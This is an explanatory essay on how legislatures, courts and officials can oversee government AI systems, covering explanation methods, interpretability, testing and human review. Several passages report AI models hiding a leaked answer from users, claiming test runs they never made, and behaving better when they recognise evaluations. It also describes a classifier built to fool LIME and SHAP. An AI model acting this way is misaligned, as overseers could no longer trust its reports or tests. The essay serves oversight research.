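# Democratic control over government AI systems that officials and overseers do not understand

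## What does democratic control over a government AI system require?

Democratic control over a government AI system is the power of citizens, acting through legislatures, courts and other public bodies, to decide what officials may do with the system, learn what they did with it, and correct them when they go wrong. Governments now use AI to decide benefit claims, sift intelligence, propose military targets and do a great deal of office work. Canada's first federal register of AI systems, released in November 2025, has 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86 per cent of those systems serve internal purposes, where the public seldom encounters them directly.

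Political scientists and lawyers developed the main ideas about controlling officials before government AI systems existed. Those ideas assume that someone in the government can explain why it acted as it did. With many AI systems, neither the officials who use them nor the bodies that oversee those officials can give that explanation.

### The systems and their makers

An algorithm is a set of rules that a computer follows to reach a result. In older government software, programmers write the rules, such as refusing a claim if the claimant's savings exceed a limit. A machine-learning model gets its rules from data. To build a model that predicts benefit fraud, a developer might take thousands of old claims that investigators have marked as honest or fraudulent. Each claim is recorded as a list of features, such as the claimant's rent and number of recent addresses. A training program repeatedly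 compares the model's predictions with the investigators' verdicts and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each feature counts, to improve the predictions. The finished model then scores new claims, and it carries over whatever was wrong with the old verdicts. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of policing, where a model trained on the records of an over-policed district will send more officers there, and their arrests then seem to confirm the prediction.

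Some models have so few weights that a person can read them all. A neural network, which passes data through many layers of small calculations, can have millions or billions of weights. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are very large neural networks that developers train on text, first to predict what comes next and then to follow instructions. An agency can use the same language model to summarise case files and draft refusal letters.

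Technical differences between AI systems matter for democratic control. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems only where a technical difference affects something of public importance, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic. They identify five types: hand-coded systems, whose rules people write; glass-box models, which learn from data but remain readable; black-box models, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow; general-purpose models, such as large language models; and agentic systems, which carry out tasks as well as producing answers. A finding about a hand-coded benefits calculator, for example, is weak evidence about a language model, yet 41 per cent of the recent, highly cited papers they reviewed drew conclusions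 broader than the system under study could support.

At least when Busuioc surveyed the field in 2020, most government systems were decision-support systems, in which the software recommends or ranks and a person formally decides. Agencies buy much of this technology. One company may train the model while an integrator, such as Palantir, builds it into the software that officials use.

### The chain of delegation

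Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes democratic government as a chain in which power passes down and explanations pass back up. Voters delegate power to representatives. In a parliamentary system, the representatives delegate most of it to a cabinet of ministers, and the ministers delegate much of theirs to civil servants and agencies. Civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters at the next election. In the United States, the chain splits because voters elect Congress and the president separately. Congress creates and funds the agencies, and the president directs them.

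An AI system lengthens the chain of accountability at the bottom. Officials who once used their own judgement now rely partly on the output of software that an integrator built around a developer's model. The companies answer to the agency under a contract, but they do not answer to the legislature as a minister does, and nobody can hold the model itself to account. Busuioc therefore places responsibility on the people who supply, buy and use the system.

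Policy choices are delegated through this extension, often without anybody noticing. The designer of a fraud model must trade off catching more cheats against flagging fewer honest claimants. The designer must also choose among several definitions of fairness between groups, because, as Busuioc explains, a risk score generally cannot satisfy all of them at once. That choice is political, but if the agency never asks about it, an engineer makes it without any minister or legislator knowing it exists.

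### Answering to a forum

This section uses "accountability" in Bovens's narrow sense, rather than in the common, loose sense of good government. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may suffer consequences. The actor may be an official or a whole agency. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), a professional body or the electorate.

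The relationship has three steps. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and why. Next, the forum questions the actor, testing both the information and the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose penalties but still secure redress, and having to explain one's conduct in front of television cameras is also a consequence. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, because otherwise an official who supplies information does so only as a favour to the forum.

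Publishing a description of its software does not by itself make an agency accountable, because the agency may never have to answer questions about it. Different overseers also need different explanations. A court hearing an appeal needs the reasons for one decision, whereas an auditor may care more about the system's cost and its error rate over a hundred thousand decisions.

### Control in advance

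Accountability in this sense looks backwards. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement of the same three steps, allows that forums may watch conduct as it happens but still holds that accountability "basically takes place ex post", after the event. Control is a broader idea, and Bovens counts among its instruments laws, regulations, direct orders and financial incentives, all of which can steer conduct before anyone acts. For an AI system, the main instruments are a statute that permits or forbids a use, a budget that does or does not fund it, and the terms of the supplier's contract.

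Control in advance and review afterwards depend on each other. Officials who expect questions later tend to adjust their conduct beforehand, and a forum that judges conduct needs a standard, usually a rule set earlier. This dependence is stronger with AI systems. If the purchase contract does not require the supplier to keep records of outputs and open the model to independent testers, a court or auditor may later find that the evidence does not exist or belongs to a company that refuses to share it. Busuioc argues that public bodies which buy software on such terms give up their ability to meet their legal duties of disclosure. Advance control is not enough either, since nobody drafting a statute or a contract can foresee how a model will treat every case.

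### Patrols and alarms

Legislatures have limited time, so how they find out that something needs explaining matters a lot. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two methods, and Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, sets out their definitions. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative to find and deter violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain of violations and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

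McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress relied mostly on alarms. Johnson also reports later figures from the political scientist Joel Aberbach that show more patrolling than responding to alarms in domestic policy, so the balance varies by period and subject. Alarms appeal to legislators because the people with the most at stake do the searching, and a legislator who helps them earns public credit.

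But somebody has to know there is something to complain about. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, show how the method breaks down in intelligence work, where few outsiders can see what an agency does. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told them that intelligence is "a black box", meaning that it lacks the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of the federal government. Congress could not use its ordinary tools to rouse public opinion against the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of international calls and emails. The public controversy came after the *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005.

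An AI system can produce the same result in a benefits office, even though the office is far less secret than a spy agency. A person whose refusal letter doesn't mention a risk score may complain about the refusal but not the score, so her complaint looks like any other disputed claim. If a model wrongly flags people who move house, the pattern is often visible only across hundreds of files, and each claimant sees only her own. Some errors lead to no complaints to legislators, such as a model's failure to send an inspector to a dangerous building.

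Where alarms fail, overseers have to rely on patrols, which depend heavily on the cooperation of the agency being inspected. *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) quotes Mary Sturtevant, a committee staff member who wrote in 1992 that the committee was "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". Grossman and Simon cite former senator Mike DeWine's complaint that intelligence officials answer questions only if the overseer thinks to ask the right ones. Similarly, an inspector who does not know that a benefits office uses a model is unlikely to ask how often the model is wrong.

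### Three sources of opacity

An overseer who asks about a system may still be unable to get or understand the answer, and what can be done about that depends on the reason. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the way machine-learning algorithms work at scale.

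In principle, disclosure can remedy secrecy. A legislature can require an agency to publish information about a system, or a contract can give inspectors confidential access where publication would do harm. Companies resist by claiming trade secrets, which the US Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure. Outsiders can sometimes investigate a system even when its maker won't disclose how it works. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its method secret, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Busuioc recounts how journalists at *ProPublica* compared its scores with what defendants later did and reported a bias against Black defendants, which the company disputed. The journalists could do this only because they could obtain both the scores and the later criminal records. Outsiders usually have neither when the state itself keeps an opaque system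 secret. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination of opacity and state secrecy the "double black box".

Training, recruitment and independent experts who work for the forum can remedy a lack of skill. This mostly takes money and patience, but Busuioc observes that agencies often adopt algorithms because of budget cuts, which leave little to spend on people who could check them.

Complexity is harder to address, because even when the weights of a large neural network are published, an expert cannot tell from them why it scored one person as it did. Busuioc describes networks with thousands of features and millions of weights, whose intermediate steps need not match any concept a person would recognise. Hand-written rules can also become too complex, and Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of them can interact in ways nobody can understand. The remedies are to choose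 a simpler system, to test the complex one from outside and judge it by its results, or to keep it away from decisions that require reasons. A simpler system is sometimes just as accurate. Busuioc cites research in which models with two or three features predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. That is good evidence for risk scores of this type, but it probably does not extend to tasks such as reading documents or satellite images, where no three-feature substitute is in prospect.

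### A refused claim

A hypothetical case shows how these sources of opacity affect the three steps of accountability. A woman applies for housing benefit, and the agency's software gives her claim a fraud-risk score of 87 out of 100. Under office guidance, caseworkers should refuse claims that score above 80 unless the documents settle every doubt. The caseworker refuses her claim, and she appeals to a tribunal. In this case, the agency is the actor and the tribunal is the forum.

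The agency's first duty is to inform the tribunal. If it keeps the score secret, its letter gives only "insufficient evidence of eligibility", and the appeal is about payslips rather than the score. If it discloses everything, a tribunal without technical skill cannot read the file, so it appoints an expert. With a simple model, the expert can report that three changes of address in two years added 40 points, and the woman can reply that two landlords in a row sold the flats she was renting. With a large neural network, the expert can reproduce the 87 and perhaps establish how many people with similar scores turned out to be honest, but cannot reliably say what in her file produced the number, so she has nothing to reply to.

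When a tribunal questions officials who cannot explain a decision, it needs to know why they can't. Suppose a caseworker says she refused a claim because the score was above 80, but she can't say why it was above 80. If the supplier has forbidden disclosure, the tribunal can order it. If the caseworker merely lacks the knowledge, an engineer from the supplier may have it. If nobody has it, further questions to the staff are useless and the tribunal must ask for another kind of evidence, such as test results.

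A tribunal that never learns of the score will not judge the agency's use of it or impose consequences for it. One that learns of the score but cannot understand it may blame the caseworker, who followed her instructions, when the fault lay in the threshold or the training data. Bovens holds that judging each official by his or her own contribution is morally the most adequate approach, but that outsiders often struggle to discover who contributed what, which is known as the problem of many hands. Here the caseworker trusted the guidance, the manager who wrote it trusted the supplier, and the supplier trained the model on the agency's own records. None of them may have had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The tribunal can still set the refusal aside and order a new decision without the score. The woman may then get her benefit while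 the model keeps scoring other claimants in the same way, because nobody has found out what to change.

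## What can anyone know about how an AI system reaches its outputs?

What the tribunal's expert could learn about a refused claim depends on the kind of software that produced the score. If the agency and its supplier gave her everything they have, including the code, the weights, the training data, the logs and as much of the engineers' time as she wanted, secrecy and lack of skill would no longer limit her. The only remaining obstacle would be the system's complexity.

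### What full access reveals

If programmers wrote the rules, the expert can follow the claim through the code and identify the rule that produced the refusal. She can also compare each rule with the statute it is supposed to carry out. This comparison matters because, according to Rystrøm and colleagues, the failures of American benefits platforms such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS typically came from wrongly coded rules or from software that distorted the policy. To find out whom a correct rule hurts, she needs the claimants' records as well as the code. For example, a rule that refuses anyone who has been out of work for more than six months looks neutral, but it may exclude women on maternity leave.

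A risk model with few weights is nearly as easy to read. A Pennsylvania county uses one such model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An auditor can read the weights and see which features raise a score.

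The weights do not justify the score, because each one records only how a feature correlated with a label in past cases. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, based on its own earlier admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's staff evidently had. The expert in the housing case therefore also has to check whether the label "fraud" in the old files meant a court's finding, an investigator's suspicion or an unanswered letter.

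An auditor can't read the weights of larger risk models as she can those of smaller ones, but she can still examine the data and run experiments. Amazon scrapped a tool for screening job applicants that had learned from ten years of CVs to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. This bias arose from many weak signals in combination, and Rystrøm and colleagues point out that no single rule contained it. An auditor could therefore find it only by studying the tool's results.

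With full access to a large language model, the expert has billions of weights and a record of every calculation for a given prompt. She can delete a sentence from the claimant's file, rerun the prompt and see whether the recommendation changes. She may have to repeat each run many times, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. But she cannot tell from the calculations why the model made its recommendation. She is also least likely to get full access to this kind of system, because an outside company trained the model and the agency can neither control nor fully inspect the training. Agencies may then be tempted to rely on the developer's general test scores. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, built on outside models, without enough testing on local rules, and it wrongly told employers that they could take part of their workers' tips.

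### Explanations made after the fact

Where nobody can read a model, engineers often supply a post-hoc explanation, a simpler account of one output that they produce afterwards. One widely used method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). Applied to a claim that scored 87, it works like this:

1. Make several thousand copies of the claim, changing some of the features at random in each.
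2. Run every copy through the model and record its score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that closely resemble the original claim.
4. Fit a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few features, that predicts the recorded scores as well as possible.
5. Report the features with the largest weights in the formula as the reasons for the 87.

The formula approximates the model's behaviour around this one claim. It is not the calculation that produced the score, and it can be a poor fit.

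SHAP, an alternative method from Lundberg and Lee (2017), divides the difference between a claimant's score and a typical claimant's score among the features. It replaces the typical claimant's values with the real claimant's one at a time, records how much the score changes each time, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders of replacement.

These two methods can give different reasons for the same score. For example, a model might add 40 points for three changes of address in two years and nothing for any further change. A typical claimant, with no moves and an ordinary rent, scores 35. Another claimant has moved six times, and her high rent adds 12 points, so she scores 35 + 40 + 12 = 87. SHAP attributes 40 points to the moves and 12 to the rent. If LIME counts only close copies, it compares her with people who moved five or seven times. Their moves also add 40 points,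 so LIME gives rent as the main reason.

Both methods are working correctly. SHAP measures what separates the claimant from a typical one, and LIME measures what a small change to her file would do. But the agency's choice of method determines which reason appears in its letter, and if the letter cites her rent, she will not think to explain why she moved.

A supplier could exploit these methods to hide what its system relies on. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that relied on race when it received real criminal records and switched to harmless features when it received the artificial copies that such methods generate. The explanations often named the harmless features. An inspector with full access could find the switch in the code, but a defendant who had only the explanation could not.

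### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but this text, called a chain of thought, may not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) frames this as a requirement that the prompt affect the answer only through the written reasoning. When the reasoning is unfaithful, some of the prompt's influence bypasses the text and leaves no trace in it.

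Experimenters can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor would choose it. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the experimenters check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned in 25 per cent of cases the hints it had used, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In a benefits office, a note in the file calling the claimant difficult might act as a hint. It could change the recommendation while the written reasoning discussed only her payslips.

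Other experiments alter the model's written reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests that insert mistakes into the reasoning steps or replace those steps with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the steps were probably not needed to reach it.

Newer models have not removed the difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports coding tasks in which the solution had been left in the model's working files. In a small sample, the model used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. The test examined the final message, not the chain of thought, but a busy official would read the final message. In another session, an early version of the model reported that one of two game strategies "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had run no tests.

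Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer right. A model might need written reasoning for a long calculation of someone's entitlement, but probably not for a one-line judgement that a letter looks suspicious. Models also need it less as they improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

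### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text, rather than its written reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to turn these numbers into sentences. The researchers train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must have carried. The trained pairs recovered between 60 and 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

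The method helped researchers explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into numbers and fed those into the model. The rhyme changed about half the time.

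An investigator can use such a tool to form a suspicion and then check it by other means, but the tool's output would be poor evidence by itself in a tribunal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often get the theme right and the details wrong, for instance by naming a king whom the text never mentioned. If a description concerns what the model was treating as true, investigators have no independent record to check it against. The descriptions also leave a fifth or more of the variation unexplained, and that portion could include whatever decided the case.

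Interpretability researchers have scaled back their aims. Lindsey describes a change of priorities at Anthropic, whose interpretability team long sought to understand neural networks fully and now concentrates on work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). As of December 2026, researchers can sometimes trace a particular oddity to its cause, but no one can produce a complete and checkable account of why a large model recommended refusing a particular claim.

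Even these partial methods require access to the model's internals. An agency that rents a closed model through an integrator usually lacks that access, and so do its overseers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should have it because tests based on outputs alone are becoming less useful for detecting deception.

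### What a run of clean tests proves

An agency that cannot explain its system can still measure how often the system fails. If the system makes no errors in n independent test cases, the agency can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If each decision has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of getting all n cases right is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

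For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, which still allows about 100 wrong decisions in every 100,000. The agency would need 300,000 clean tests to lower the bound to one in 100,000.

The bound is also weaker for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 test cases involve people who have moved house repeatedly, the tests show only that the failure rate for those people is below 3/60, or 5 per cent. A model that is wrong about one in 25 of them would still have about a 9 per cent chance of passing all 60 tests.

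Test cases have to be independent. A tester learns little more from 3,000 rewordings of 30 claims than from the 30 claims themselves, and even if the system handles all 30 correctly, its true failure rate could still be 10 per cent. Someone also has to know the right answer in each case, which is straightforward for an entitlement calculation but much harder for a prediction of fraud. Once the supplier updates the model, the old results are for a system that is no longer in use.

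Above all, the real cases must resemble the tests. A benefits agency can draw its tests at random from last year's claims, and the bound then holds as long as new claims are similar. The Pentagon's testing offices cannot draw a random sample of cases from a future war.

### When the model can recognise a test

Language models add another difficulty, because their behaviour may depend on whether a prompt looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best in its family.

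These models had been asked the question directly, so the result does not show that they draw the distinction unprompted. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found signs that some models do. They found the distinction in the activations of all six open models they examined, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale at the best layer. Yet when they gave the models 1,000 test prompts, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no hint that the prompt might be a test. An overseer who searches the written reasoning for such remarks will miss most of what the activations contain.

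Whether a model can tell a test from real use matters less than whether it behaves differently as a result, and the evidence on this comes from experiments that alter the model's internal workings. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more, which suggests that some of its good conduct had depended on recognising the test.

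The opposite effect can also occur. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (2025), note that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) found that one open model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of its abilities than when it mentioned a test of its limits. A test result may therefore overstate or understate the risk, and the tester may not know which.

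A model may still behave differently in tests after remarks about testing are removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add a certain kind of annotation more often in tests than in ordinary work. After they eliminated every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still added the annotations 7 per cent more often in tests. A smaller model treated the same way added them 65 per cent more often. Because the researchers trained this habit in deliberately, the experiment shows that such a habit can persist without detectable mentions of testing, but it does not show how common such habits are.

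Developers already distrust some of their own results because a model may recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests (quoted in Willison 2025). The tests were many variants of three extreme situations, including blackmail and attempted murder. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model for the same reason.

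None of these studies tested benefit claims, and a routine file gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than a murder plot does. The practical danger for an agency is that a model may recognise test cases that its staff or supplier invented. Real past files are safer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more realistic prompts reduced the signs of test recognition inside the model. Another option is to adjust the model's activations. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) did this to a model trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved in tests as it did in ordinary use. This again requires access to the model's internals.

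### Does legitimate use require understanding?

Officials may not need to understand a system if good tests can show that it works. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr defend a version of this view in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They argue that American law has never required total transparency from government, and that an agency can meet its legal duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. The agency would say what the model predicts, which data it uses and how well it performed in tests, but would not have to explain why a particular claimant received a particular score.

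Coglianese and Lehr concede that machine-learning forecasts are hard to explain, and they defend only responsible use of the models. They also expected technical progress to make algorithms easier to explain. They were writing about forecasting models. For large language models, the record since then is mixed. Researchers have better tools for examining the models' internal workings, but the models' written reasoning has become less informative.

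In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of opaque algorithms hold machines to a higher standard than people. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about what led them to a decision, yet we accept a caseworker's reasons without expecting her to describe what happened in her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues concede that transparency matters and that algorithmic decisions also need justifying, but they want the justification to give ordinary reasons rather than describe the system's internal workings.

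The hint experiments support half of this argument: language models, like people, give plausible reasons that leave out what influenced them. But when a caseworker refuses a claim because the payslips are missing, she commits herself to that reason. If the claimant brings the payslips, she must pay or find a new reason and defend it. A LIME printout creates no such commitment, because the claimant may fix what it lists and still score above 80. A single model also applies the same mistake to every file, whereas caseworkers have different blind spots, so a colleague or an appeal may catch one person's mistake.

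Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that people often don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model completely, since one that did would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the person reading it cannot tell which group her case is in. Rudin reports that simple models often do as well as complex ones on records with meaningful features, as with COMPAS. She proposes that nobody use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

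That proposal still allows black boxes wherever no interpretable model can match them. Rudin also accepts that good interpretable models take more work and expertise to build. Rystrøm and colleagues are less optimistic about the trade-off. They warn that a model that has to stay simple can most easily reach an acceptable overall accuracy by fitting the majority and neglecting minorities and unusual cases. An agency can check whether this has happened by comparing both models' error rates for each group, and so settle the dispute for its own system before buying it.

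Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that those who exercise power must be able to explain their decisions even when their AI systems work well. People may exercise power over others only if they have the authority to do so and follow proper procedures, and members of the political community must be able to tell whether these conditions hold. They cannot tell if the powerful are unable to explain how they decide, including how they use their computational tools. A low error rate does not remove the need for an explanation, because an accurate system may still pursue an aim that nobody authorised or rely on grounds that the law forbids. Lazar's standard requires that reasonably competent members of the community be able to make this judgement, not that every citizen follow the mathematics.

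In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people subject to an institution's decisions need to be able to look after their own interests in dealing with it. They have to know the rules so they can plan around them, and how the rules were applied so they can challenge a mistake. She asks for an explanation of the rules and their justification, not a full account of the software, so her position is closer to Zerilli's than it first appears.

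Coglianese and Lehr disagree with Vredenburgh about what an explanation must allow the person to do. Under Coglianese and Lehr's account, the woman who lost her housing benefit would learn that high scores have predicted fraud accurately across thousands of claims. She could pass that on to her member of parliament, who might question whether the agency should use the score at all, but it would not help her appeal. Under Vredenburgh's, she would learn that her moves had counted against her, and she could answer that. An interpretable model could supply that explanation. Otherwise, it has to come from a caseworker who examined the file and made a decision for her own reasons.

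## Does a human who approves each decision keep control of it?

Many governments require an official to approve an AI system's output before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. If the official reads the file and is free to disagree with the system, she can give the claimant reasons for the decision and answer a tribunal's questions. If she approves every output without checking it, the system has in effect made the decision, even though she signed it.

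### Why governments rely on approval

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone. The best known of these is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Another 14 emphasize that officials may depart from the software's output, and seven require human input to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

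Green traces the appeal of these policies to an old tension in public administration. Officials should treat everyone alike, which favours fixed rules, but they should also respond to each person's circumstances, which takes discretion. Software is supposed to make decisions consistent, and human approval appears to restore discretion. Human approval also helps an agency defend a controversial system. Allegheny County answered critics of its child-welfare score by stressing that supervisors had "full discretion" over which calls to investigate.

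An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign off on each one. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives the example of police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using the HART tool to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The paper recommends that agencies treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

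### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, information that does not come from the system, the competence to judge the output, and the authority to refuse it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that 28 participants in a pathology experiment relied more on an AI's advice, on average, when they were under time pressure. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations and were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A benefits office creates the same incentive if its software accepts an approval with one click but requires a written justification for every override.

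A reviewer also needs information from outside the system. A caseworker who sees only the score and the data behind it cannot tell whether the data are true. To check them, she needs the payslips or a telephone call to the claimant. Similarly, a military analyst who checks a proposed target against the database that supplied its location will repeat the system's mistake if the entry is years out of date. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, among other failures, for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

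Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than the staff do, and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' errors, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising automation also erodes the skills needed to supervise it, and that this matters most in rare events. For example, a caseworker who has spent five years approving fraud scores has had little practice at recognising fraud.

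The caseworker in the housing case also lacked authority, since office guidance tied her decision to the score. The EDPS paper notes that even where the rules allow an override, officials may hold back because they fear the consequences for themselves if the system turns out to have been right. The same paper describes how England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm in 2020 that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

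### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. It can lead an official to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject output that is more reliable than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew rejected the computer system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down in 1988.

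Green concluded that the vast majority of research shows people failing to oversee algorithms reliably, both by trusting them too much and by overriding them badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

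People may defer to an algorithm no more than they would to a human expert. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others, and participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In a second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more willing to follow either adviser when the advice predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. When they repeated the work with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory investigations of childcare benefits, they again found no automation bias, but they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that the scandal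 had made officials more alert to discrimination.

*'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, found another kind of selective deference. The officers followed a mock predictive policing system's recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition. In a larger study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. According to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

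Review is useful only if the reviewer and the system make different mistakes. Suppose a model trained on prejudiced records flags too many minority claimants, and caseworkers accept those flags more readily than flags on other claimants. The caseworkers might catch a respectable share of the model's errors overall but miss most of the errors it makes against minority claimants.

Officials may defer to algorithms less in real offices than in experiments. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026) reviews field research in which professional judgement often reduced an algorithm's influence. In Virginia, higher risk scores led judges to impose longer sentences, but the judges used their discretion in ways that changed the tool's effects, and the promised gains in public safety did not appear. Ethnographers who studied a police department and a criminal court found staff resisting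 such tools. Where staff did adopt the tools, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organisation. This makes oversight harder, because an overseer then has to find the hidden human decisions as well as examine an opaque system.

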